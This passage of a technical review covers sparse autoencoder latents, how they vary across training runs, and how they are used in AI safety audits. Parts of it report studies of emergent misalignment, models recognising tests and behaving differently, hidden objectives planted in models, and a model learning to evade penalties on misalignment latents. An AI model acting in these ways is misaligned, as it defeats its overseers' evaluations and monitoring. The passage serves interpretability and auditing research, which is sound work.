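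The paper presents this as evidence against the subspace account. It counts against the idea that stable latents are arbitrary members of a shared subspace, but the correlations cover only latents that recur, and Gerasimov and colleagues use shared subspaces to explain the ones that don't. An unstable latent could still be one of many possible axes in a plane that appears in every run.

The classifier also transfers between models. Fitted on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia 410M, compared with 0.831 for a classifier fitted on Pythia 410M itself. On GPT-2 Small it initially scored 0.414, worse than guessing, but rescaling the six statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads raised the score to 0.772.

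### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents can respond to the same tokens and still play different causal roles. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested causal effects directly, though in image models. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with an L1 penalty from different seeds and paired their latents by decoder direction. Li then removed each latent in a pair separately from the model's activations. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change.

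| Model and layer | Active latents per image patch | Pairs that pass | Pairs with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 20% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 52% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 76 | 70% | 79% | 89% |

Every pair that passed had a similarity above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. When Li shuffled the counterparts among the trained latents, no pair passed. So closely matched latents often do the same thing in the network, but many pairs that meet the usual threshold don't.

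The reason is clear from what each latent contributes at the layer where it is removed. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across image patches, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

The squared difference is smallest at $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. Li's limit allows a difference of at most half the contribution's size, or 0.25 when squared, so $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 therefore can't make nearly the same contribution by this standard, even if they are active on exactly the same patches. Latents whose activations have a similarity of 0.90 would need a decoder similarity of at least about 0.96.

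Contributions at the layer predicted the effect on the output well. A rule based on this formula was wrong for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Researchers could use it to screen matches without running the rest of the model for every latent.

Li also tested whether several latents in the second SAE could jointly replace a latent that had no close counterpart there. Even the best weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents almost never worked, passing for at most 11 pairs in any setting. This looks like evidence against the subspace view, under which the second dictionary should contain the same content along different axes.

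But even a pure rotation would fail this test. In the earlier example, three directions in a plane and their rotated copies each reconstruct every point on the circle. The rotated latents switch on and off at different places around the circle, however, so the best weighted sum of their contributions misses about 65% of the squared size of one original latent's contribution. A better test of the subspace view would remove a whole group of latents in one SAE and the matching group in the other.

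### Recurring latents that match neurons

Agreement between two dictionaries doesn't show that the network computes with either one. For MLP layers, researchers can compare the latents with the network's own neurons.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) made this comparison with transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a large dictionary of sparsely active latents, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each latent reads from an encoder direction and writes to a decoder direction, much like a neuron.

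In the models they studied, a neuron computes two numbers from the input $\mathbf{x}$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to one of them and multiplies the results:

$$a_i=\sigma(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

The neuron responds mainly to the direction $\mathbf{u}_i+\mathbf{g}_i$ when $a_i$ is large and positive, and to $\mathbf{u}_i-\mathbf{g}_i$ when $a_i$ is large and negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. A latent matches a neuron, in their definition, if its encoder and decoder directions both have a high cosine similarity, usually above 0.7, to those of the same unit.

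They trained pairs of TopK transcoders from different seeds on the 10,240-neuron MLP in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They used both the encoder and the decoder to count shared latents, much as Paulo and Belrose did.

| Width | Shared latents | Shared and matching a neuron | Shared but not matching a neuron | Neuron share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8k | 7.6k | 2.2k | 78% |
| 65k | 13.0k | 9.6k | 3.4k | 74% |
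| 128k | 16.5k | 11.1k | 5.4k | 67% |
| 256k | 20.4k | 12.6k | 7.8k | 62% |
| 1M | 22.0k | 10.5k | 11.5k | 48% |

At the smallest width, over three quarters of the recurring latents are near-copies of neurons. Widening the dictionary about thirtyfold only raises the number of recurring latents from 9,800 to 22,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that 22,000 is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons, and conclude that widening transcoders is unlikely to reveal many more consistent features.

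Of the 12,200 shared latents gained between the narrowest and widest dictionaries, about 9,300 do not match a neuron. In the widest dictionary, these make up just over half of the shared latents. They are a tiny fraction of its million latents, but retraining finds them again.

Two other results suggest that the neuron-matched latents are more faithful to the MLP's computation. One concerns the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. A transcoder has a Jacobian too:

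$$\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\mathbf{d}_i\,\mathbf{e}_i^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared public Gemma Scope transcoders with the original MLP in this way. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Using only the neuron-matched latents gave the same figure, while using only the others gave about 0.05.

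This test favours latents that resemble neurons, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of similar terms, one per neuron. It also covers only small changes to the input, so a latent that combines many neurons could describe a large change well and still score badly. Still, the total of 0.3 is low, so the transcoder reproduces the MLP's output without closely following how the MLP computes it.

In a TopK transcoder with 262,144 latents, the encoder directions of neuron-matched latents ended training almost perpendicular to their random starting directions. The other latents moved less, with a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions. This explains much of the seed dependence in that transcoder, because latents that keep part of a random start will differ between runs.

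Short training may be part of the reason. The transcoder was trained on about 490 million tokens, so each latent was active roughly 120,000 times on average. In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the average was about 3.9 million. In a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width, most live latents moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

Deliberately choosing the starting point also affects which latents a transcoder learns. Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's encoders near the neurons' directions and otherwise trained it as usual. It reached the same loss faster than with a random start, and 92% of its latents had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after the random start. The training loss therefore doesn't force most latents towards neurons or away from them.

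### Whether neurons are the natural basis

One advantage of neurons as a natural basis is that they don't depend on a dictionary's seed or width. In the later layers of the 13 public transcoders, the latents that match neurons account for roughly half of all latent activations, even though they usually make up a small part of the dictionary. Researchers may have given up on neurons too early because of superposition, at least for these layers.

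Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested neurons as a replacement for the MLP by keeping only the most active ones on each token. With an added linear map, the pruned neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders, though they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Part of this advantage may exist because the researchers trained the linear map partly to preserve the predictions.

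The main problem is still that neurons are not atomic. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, but over their full range they were harder. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons into a cleaner detector for "red".

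Transcoders also find specific concepts that no single neuron isolates. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. They chose the best transcoder latent for each pair and checked the text on which it was most active. That text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the best neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these word pairs or the transcoder only finds them in the text.

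The link between recurrence and neurons also depends on the design of the transcoder. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's JumpReLU transcoder with 262,144 latents, about 67,000 latents recurred across seeds, but only about 13,000 matched a neuron. They have no explanation for the other recurring latents, around four fifths of the total. This seriously limits the paper's broader claim that only neuron-matched latents correspond stably to something in the MLP.

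Most of the evidence comes from later layers. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, few active latents match neurons. The researchers found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on an MLP's output, where 83% of neuron-matched latents recurred but only 1.2% of the others did. They did not study the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own, so their results don't explain the stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found there in GPT-2.

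Neurons also can't explain all the agreement that Paulo and Belrose found, even though they trained their main SAEs on an MLP's output. About 13,800 latents recurred in that experiment, but the MLP has only 3,072 neurons. Even if each neuron accounted for two latents, more than half of the recurring latents would remain unexplained.

### Animals and attributes

A neuron's input weights show which direction it responds to, but most SAEs are trained on activations alone. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, has argued that SAEs trained this way could miss some of the directions a network uses, even if they all learn the same latents.

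In Bushnaq's example, a language model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space. The dimensions correspond to attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal is a combination of them. Some later circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read attribute directions. One might use furriness to work out whether a person with allergies is at risk, and another might use the size direction for houses and economies as well as animals.

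The network uses both the animals and the attributes, but a single dictionary can't give both the values that the network uses. The activation for an elephant equals the elephant direction, and it also equals the sum of fifty attribute directions. Adding the two descriptions would give twice the activation. Halving the weights would restore the total, but then every latent would have only half the value that the network's circuits read.

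The L1 penalty in an SAE would strongly favor animal latents over attribute latents. If the elephant direction has length 1 and its fifty attributes are perpendicular and equally strong, each attribute has a strength of $1/\sqrt{50}$, about 0.14. The L1 penalty for representing an elephant is then 1 with a single elephant latent and $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.1, with fifty attribute latents. Every seed might therefore return the same thousand animal latents. A researcher looking for the circuit that reads size would then find a thousand small connections to animal latents instead of one connection to a size latent.

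Recurrence would then be good evidence that the animal directions exist but no evidence that the dictionary is complete. The network would also have no natural basis in the usual sense, even though each circuit reads specific directions.

Critics reply that the attributes are the real units in this example, because the model represents an elephant only through its attributes. If an elephant and a rabbit had exactly the same attributes, they argue, the model couldn't represent them as different animals. Bushnaq answers that some circuits respond specifically to the elephant direction, and that describing those circuits in terms of attributes would be needlessly complicated.

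Another reply is that an SAE has a limited number of latents to cover the many subjects a language model handles. It may learn fifty attributes because it has too few latents to represent a thousand animals individually. In that case, the dictionary's width would determine whether the SAE finds the network's representations of attributes or of individual animals, and a wider dictionary could be a worse match for what some circuits read.

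The example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often real networks work like this. Bushnaq suspects they often do, because there is little reason for separate circuits to share one set of directions.

### Decomposing the weights instead

If different circuits read different directions, researchers could look for the circuits first and infer the directions from them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this by splitting a network's weights into small parts. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

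$$\mathbf{W}\approx\sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\,\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}.$$

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes its result along another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. The subcomponents have to sum to the weights, but the directions they read don't have to sum to the activations, so one subcomponent can read "elephant" while another reads "size".

The method, VPD, also requires that only a few subcomponents matter on each input. A separate function learns to predict which ones matter. Training then removes the others, fully or partly and in many combinations, and checks that the network's output stays the same. Some of these combinations are chosen to change the output as much as possible.

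This requirement discourages feature splitting. Suppose VPD replaced one real mechanism with ten specialised copies and marked only one as important on a given input. Some tests would leave the other nine on as well, making the output too large and raising the training loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in their main run. VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents each time and performed about equally well. By contrast, the number of live latents in transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary width. The VPD result is the best evidence so far of a decomposition whose size doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of width, but a constant count doesn't show that each run found the same subcomponents.

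Many of the subcomponents are also interpretable. In one attention layer, a subcomponent responds to the word "it" and interacts with another that responds to forms of "to be". Together they help detect phrases such as "it is".

The decomposition is less reliable under stronger tests. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful ways to remove subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions don't change. It rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160, so some supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter in combination. They argue that complete robustness to such attacks may not be desirable, but say that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps or more.

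Decomposing weights also requires choosing a basis. For example, a matrix that copies a two-dimensional input to its output is the sum of two subcomponents that copy the horizontal and vertical parts, but any other pair of perpendicular directions works just as well. VPD chooses between such solutions by favouring fewer subcomponents on each input. Its choice can depend on the text the researchers use and on how strongly they prioritise simplicity, much as an SAE's dictionary depends on its data and sparsity.

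In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) propose using activations to settle the choice. Their method decomposes activations and weights together and ties each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrate it on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model than the one Bushnaq and colleagues used. The method gives weight components a clearer meaning, but if the activation features change with the seed or width, the weight components tied to them may change too.

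## What a single latent can support in a safety audit

AI companies already cite individual latents as evidence about the safety of their models. If a second training run could replace many of the latents in a dictionary, an auditor needs to know which conclusions would lose their support. The claim that a latent's direction changes a model's behaviour depends much less on the dictionary than the claim that the model has no latent for deception.

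### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment occurs when developers fine-tune a model, training it further on a small dataset of one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, and it starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used an SAE to look for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

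"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, before chat training. The researchers ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations at every token. They kept the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, adjusted the steering strength for each so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and ended with ten latents.

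The most effective latent is called the "toxic persona" latent because it fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models in the main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although those models still scored zero for misalignment.

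In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on latents whose activation fell after the same fine-tuning. The one that fell most is especially active on the marker that opens the assistant's answer. Adding its direction back left both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. A latent's effect can be clearer than its meaning, since some of the other latents that reduced misalignment have labels with no obvious link to it, such as "sad news" and "quotes in official announcements".

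Both studies use the same dictionary, and Wang and colleagues report no SAE with another seed or width. Short training is probably not a problem, because with 64 active latents on each of 136 billion tokens, each latent fired about 4.1 million times on average, slightly more than in the GPT-2 experiment with 96 seeds. But this dictionary is 128 times as wide as the GPT-2 one, and nobody has published a seed comparison for SAEs of that size on GPT-4o.

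Other evidence suggests the finding doesn't depend on this one dictionary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which separately fine-tuned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space. Its own method extracts the persona representation before any misaligned model exists.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also compares latents before and after fine-tuning and selects similar kinds. This similarity is weaker support, because the researchers chose the latents partly by hand and, following earlier work, prioritized explanations that mention jailbreaks, toxic content or sarcasm.

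### Evaluation awareness in Claude

In a system card, a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) uses latents to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use.

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It used this SAE to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, some of the largest increases were in latents that Anthropic labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The top-ten lists of increases also included latents for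 JavaScript code and for colons in data files, so the researchers had to judge which increases mattered.

They then suppressed these four latents and six related ones, one at a time, by steering against their directions. They did the same with four contrastive vectors, which don't require an SAE. They computed each vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on its opposite, for example a statement that a scenario is real from a statement that it is fictional.

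Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in 100 tempting scenarios and said it was being tested in over 80% of them. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made these statements less common. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8–9%. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength had less effect on the statements and caused no misaligned actions, so disruption from strong steering doesn't fully explain the result.

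The effect was smaller in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression led to one to a few misaligned actions, compared with none before. If suppression had no effect, three misaligned actions across the two sets of 50 runs would all fall in the suppressed set about 12% of the time. In scenarios about financial crime, no vector led to any misaligned actions.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses another possible explanation for such results. A model may use its suspicion that a situation is staged to recognise misuse, and that suspicion could also protect against misuse in real deployment. Suppressing the suspicion would then cause bad behaviour without showing that the model behaves worse outside tests.

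Anthropic checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable on other snapshots. This shows that one dictionary works at several stages of training, but the card includes no results from a second dictionary trained with a different seed or width.

Later system cards also use latents. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among Anthropic's practical tools for investigating behaviour. Third-party notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describe a broader use. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the dictionary for that model included latents labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, from the same site, describes a pipeline that flagged training transcripts in which selected latents reached their 99th percentile, then grouped the transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

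### Finding a hidden objective

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could easily reproduce it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up a harder test, an auditing game on a model with a hidden objective, in which nobody told the auditors what was wrong.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tests a more controlled version on Mistral and Qwen. The researchers used small sets of added weights to give each model three objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemaic epicycles, and inserting advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each objective, they trained an SAE on the part of the activations that a reference dictionary left unexplained. They then looked for latents that responded more to transcripts with the objective than to control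 transcripts.

The text that most strongly activated the best latents often named the objective directly, for example by mentioning the dessert. Suppressing the latents reduced the rate at which the models expressed their objectives from 100% to zero in all six cases. The procedure worked in six separately trained SAEs, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular dictionary. However, the researchers ranked the latents on transcripts in which the objective was already visible. The experiment shows that an auditor can use latents to identify and control a problem they can already elicit, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

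### Firing, steering and comparing checkpoints

The simplest audit claim is that a latent fired on a particular transcript. This is a fact about how one SAE encodes the activation vector. It remains true if another SAE encodes the same vector with different latents, which can happen even when the two dictionaries share their directions.

To interpret a latent's firing, an auditor needs to know what the latent detects. A readable label is weak evidence of this because random networks also produce readable latents. A measured error rate is better evidence, and a detector with known accuracy is useful whether or not it belongs to a natural basis. Wang and colleagues tested how well the toxic persona latent detects prompts that ask a model to adopt an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separated these prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreak prompts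 with an AUROC of 0.93.

Monitoring many latents also produces false alarms. If 20 independent latents each flag the top 1% of transcripts, together they flag $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, even if nothing is wrong. An auditor can use the flags to choose which transcripts to read, but the flags alone aren't evidence of manipulation or deception.

Claims about steering depend less on the dictionary because the test changes the model directly. If adding a direction makes GPT-4o malicious and random directions of the same length don't, that result holds even if no other SAE finds the latent. But it doesn't show that the latent is the only or the best direction for the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour depends on a direction $\mathbf{d}$, and an auditor steers with a vector of length $s$ that has cosine similarity $c$ to $\mathbf{d}$. The vector's component along $\mathbf{d}$ is $cs$, and its perpendicular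 component has length $s\sqrt{1-c^2}$. A latent with a similarity of 0.7 therefore moves the activations as far along $\mathbf{d}$ as $\mathbf{d}$ itself would if the auditor makes it 1.43 times as strong. Several different dictionaries could each contain a latent that works, provided that the perpendicular component doesn't interfere.

A latent that steers well can still be useless as a monitor. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows this in a small synthetic model where the true features are known. Some features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so a latent aligned with one has a cosine similarity of −1 with the other. That counts as a perfect match if the auditor ignores the sign. Steering backwards along the latent produces the other feature, but the latent never fires when that feature is present, because its activation can't be negative.

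Bal counted 22 features that each had a closely matching latent. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 latents never fired when their feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 never fired. In a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, the matching latent failed to fire for one of seven concepts. Seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate, but auditors should still test steering and monitoring separately.

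An auditor might also claim that a latent's activation changed between two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. If the auditor uses the same dictionary for both, a new seed can't cause the difference. Wang and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on good and bad advice, which helps separate misalignment from the general effects of fine-tuning.

A latent's rank among all the changes is less reliable than the measured change itself. Suppose one broad latent rises by 0.9 on average, and a wider dictionary replaces it with three narrower latents that each cover a third of the same tokens. Each would rise by only 0.3 on average, and all three could fall below the auditor's cutoff. The rank also depends on which text is used. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona latent fell from 10th to 58th place, and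 two of their ten final latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

The comparison can also miss anything the dictionary has no latent for. An SAE trained on a base model may have no latent for something the model developed later, and the average reconstruction error could stay stable despite a change that affects only a few inputs. Wang and colleagues expected few such changes after a short fine-tuning run, but suggested that longer training may require crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on both models together.

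### Why a missing latent says little

The weakest inference is that a model doesn't represent deception because the auditor found no latent for it. The model might represent deception across several directions, or the SAE might not have learned the relevant one. The latent might also exist but not activate because of feature absorption, or it might activate but have a label the auditor doesn't recognise.

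Training more SAEs helps with only some of these problems. If a latent has reappearance probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$P(\text{missed by all } n)=(1-p)^n .$$

For $p=0.3$ and five runs, this is $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

| Reappearance probability | Missed by one run | Missed by five runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 77% | 59 |
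| 0.3 | 70% | 17% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.1% | 3 |

An overlap of 30% between two dictionaries, as Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, doesn't mean that each latent has a 30% chance of reappearing. It's the share of latents that matched. Every latent could have a probability of 0.3, in which case five more runs would miss 17% of them. Or 30% of the latents could always return and 70% never, in which case 70% would remain missing however many runs the auditor added. More generally, if $\bar p$ is the average reappearance probability, the expected share missed by $n$ runs is

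$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big]\ge(1-\bar p)^n ,$$

with equality for $n>1$ only if every latent has the same probability.

In real dictionaries, some latents are much more likely than others to reappear in another training run. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiments, two runs shared 42% of their latents. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight other runs, but they observed 35%. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues are similarly uneven.

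How much an auditor can learn from a failed search depends on whether different SAEs tend to miss the same representations. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the model represents a certain kind of deception. If each of five SAEs has an independent 30% chance of revealing that representation and none does, the probability that it exists falls to about 14%. But if there is a 30% chance that all five would reveal it and a 70% chance that none would, the four extra searches add no information, and the probability falls only to about 41%.

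Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. Researchers estimate reappearance probabilities only for latents that at least one run has found, which leaves out features that no SAE learns. The calculation also assumes that an auditor would recognise the latent if it were present.

### Leads, confirmation and simpler methods

A defender of current practice can say that an audit needs only a lead that the auditor can confirm by testing the model's behaviour, not a natural basis. If a latent for suspicious content prompts an experiment that reveals a problem, the latent is useful even if it never appears in another dictionary. Wang and colleagues used their SAE this way. They write that it "immediately yielded a set of hypotheses to investigate with causal experiments", and that they made progress faster than with simpler methods, though this is their own judgement and not a measured comparison.

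The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card allows a more direct comparison of latents and contrastive vectors, which gave similar results. In automated multi-turn audits, suppressing either the "fake or suspicious content" latent or the contrastive vector for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. An auditor who already suspected evaluation awareness could have tested for it without an SAE. The transcripts also gave grounds for that suspicion, since the model often wrote that it was being tested.

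Anthropic used the activations of its four main latents, without steering, to predict which runs of an earlier snapshot would be misaligned. It considered only runs in which the model didn't mention being tested. The predictions were better than chance but explained little of the variation between runs. The latents might therefore be one cause of good behaviour under test, but their activations would be a poor way to detect misaligned runs.

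Bal cites SAEBench, a benchmark of over 200 SAEs, which found that improvements on standard SAE measures don't reliably translate into better practical performance, so a better score doesn't guarantee a better audit tool either. This fits with using SAEs to suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, and simpler probes to detect those concepts once they are known.

This defence works only when the auditor can test the behaviour. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona latent's activation rose while the misalignment test detected nothing. Misalignment did appear at higher shares of bad data, which supported the warning, but an auditor with only the 5% model could not have told whether the warning was false. Evaluation awareness makes this problem worse, because a model that recognises tests may behave well in the experiments meant to confirm the warning.

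Low activation of a latent can also give false reassurance. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, and some of the resulting models gave answers that their grader scored as misaligned, even though the toxic persona latent was not very active in these models. They think these answers had a different cause, closely tied to incoherence, so the latent didn't necessarily fail to detect what it represents. But an auditor who used it as a general test for misalignment would have missed these cases.

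Once developers have trained a model to keep a latent inactive, the latent's inactivity is no longer good evidence that the associated behaviour is gone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment in which researchers penalised misalignment latents during fine-tuning, and the model had learned to evade the penalty by the second pass through the data. In another experiment, training against a direction for a trait led the model to represent the trait along other directions.

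### What an auditor should report

An auditor who cites a latent should state how many SAEs were trained, with which seeds and widths, and how many of them contained a counterpart to the latent. Even if a latent reappears in all five new runs, its probability of reappearing in another could still be as low as 0.55 at 95% confidence. The auditor should also check that the counterpart fires on the same text and has a similar effect when steered, since latents with similar directions can differ in both.

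Retraining a dictionary with two million latents is expensive, so an auditor may only be able to afford a narrower one. Finding a counterpart to the latent in the narrower dictionary would still be useful evidence, but failing to find one would be hard to interpret because that dictionary has fewer latents. Statistics from a single run can help predict which latents are stable, though researchers have tested this only on small models. If the latent has no counterpart in the new dictionary, the auditor can test whether a group of latents there has the same effect together.

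Auditors should report effect sizes with counts, the steering strength and the results for random latents. "Misaligned actions rose from 0 to 8 in 100 scenarios" is more informative than "the latent controls misalignment". They should also report how many latents they searched, because at a significance threshold of 1%, testing 1,000 irrelevant latents would produce about ten false positives. Auditors can control for this with decoys like Enkhbayar's or, more simply, by choosing latents on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another.

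An auditor who claims that a model lacks a problem should plant known problems in copies of the model and report how often the same search finds them. Even if the search found all of six planted problems, the auditor could conclude only that its detection rate is above about 61%, at 95% confidence, for problems like the planted ones.

The auditor should also run the same test without an SAE, on the same examples and at comparable strength, using a contrastive vector for steering or a linear probe for monitoring. If the simpler method works equally well, the auditor can support the conclusion without relying on a particular dictionary. If only the latent works, the conclusion depends more on that dictionary, so retraining it matters more.

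## What dictionary dependence does to circuit claims

An explanation of how a model reached an answer usually cites dozens of latents and the connections between them, whereas an audit may cite only one. Such an explanation usually takes the form of an attribution graph, whose nodes are active latents and whose arrows show how much each latent contributes to the next. If a new seed would replace many of the latents, much of the graph would change too, but whether the explanation would also have to change depends on its claims.

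### How researchers build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs on an 18-layer language model. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Burlington is" with "Montpelier", and a researcher wants to know whether it first identifies the state as Vermont.

The researcher starts by replacing the model's MLPs with transcoders, either one per layer or a single cross-layer transcoder whose latents each read from one layer and can write to several later ones. Shi and colleagues point out that separate transcoders may each have to relearn a feature that persists across layers.

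The researcher next adapts this replacement model to one prompt by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their original values. An error node at each layer and token position then adds whatever the transcoder missed, so the replacement model reproduces the original output exactly. This would happen with any transcoder, however poor, so the exact match is no evidence that the latents are the right ones.

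Freezing makes the effect of one latent on another linear. For per-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the contribution of a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ as a product of four factors:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,\mathbf{e}_t^{\top}\mathbf{J}\,\mathbf{d}_s .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{d}_s$ is its decoder direction, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The matrix $\mathbf{J}$ describes how a change at the source's location affects the target's location in the frozen model. If the source's activation is 2 and the other three factors multiply to 0.3, the source adds 0.6 to the target's input.

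A full graph has far too many arrows to read, so the researcher prunes the small ones and groups latents with similar roles into supernodes, such as one for everything related to Vermont. The researcher then tests the graph by intervening. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* can set latents to chosen values and show how the model's output changes. For the Burlington prompt, the researcher could suppress the Vermont supernode, activate one for another state and check whether the answer becomes that state's capital.

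### Where seed and width enter

The seed and width affect the transcoder, and every later step inherits their effects. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the output of one MLP at one token position, and let $\mathbf{g}$ describe how strongly each direction in that output directly raises the score of "Montpelier". Then

$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{y}=\sum_s a_s\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_s+\mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

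where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the part of the output that the latents don't account for. The left side comes from the original model, so it is the same for every transcoder. A new seed changes only how the graph divides this total among the latents and the error node.

This guarantee covers only direct effects. Indirect effects pass through later MLPs. A transcoder can match an MLP's output without matching how that output responds to changes in the input, as the low Jacobian similarity on Gemma 3 4B showed.

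Pruning can produce different circuit graphs when two dictionaries divide the same activations into latents differently. Suppose one dictionary has a combined latent that contributes 0.6 to the answer, while another has two simple latents that contribute 0.35 and 0.25. With a cutoff of 0.4, the first graph has an arrow and the second has none, although the layer's total effect is 0.6 in both.

The TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on Gemma 3 4B give a rough idea of how many nodes could change between seeds. Latents with a counterpart in the other seed accounted for 29.6% of activations at the smallest width and 13.7% at the largest. That is about 19 and 9 of the 64 latents active on each token, so most candidate nodes at that layer would have no counterpart. Pruning might raise the share that do, since latents that contribute more to reconstruction tend to recur more often,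 but that relationship was observed in SAEs, not transcoder graphs.

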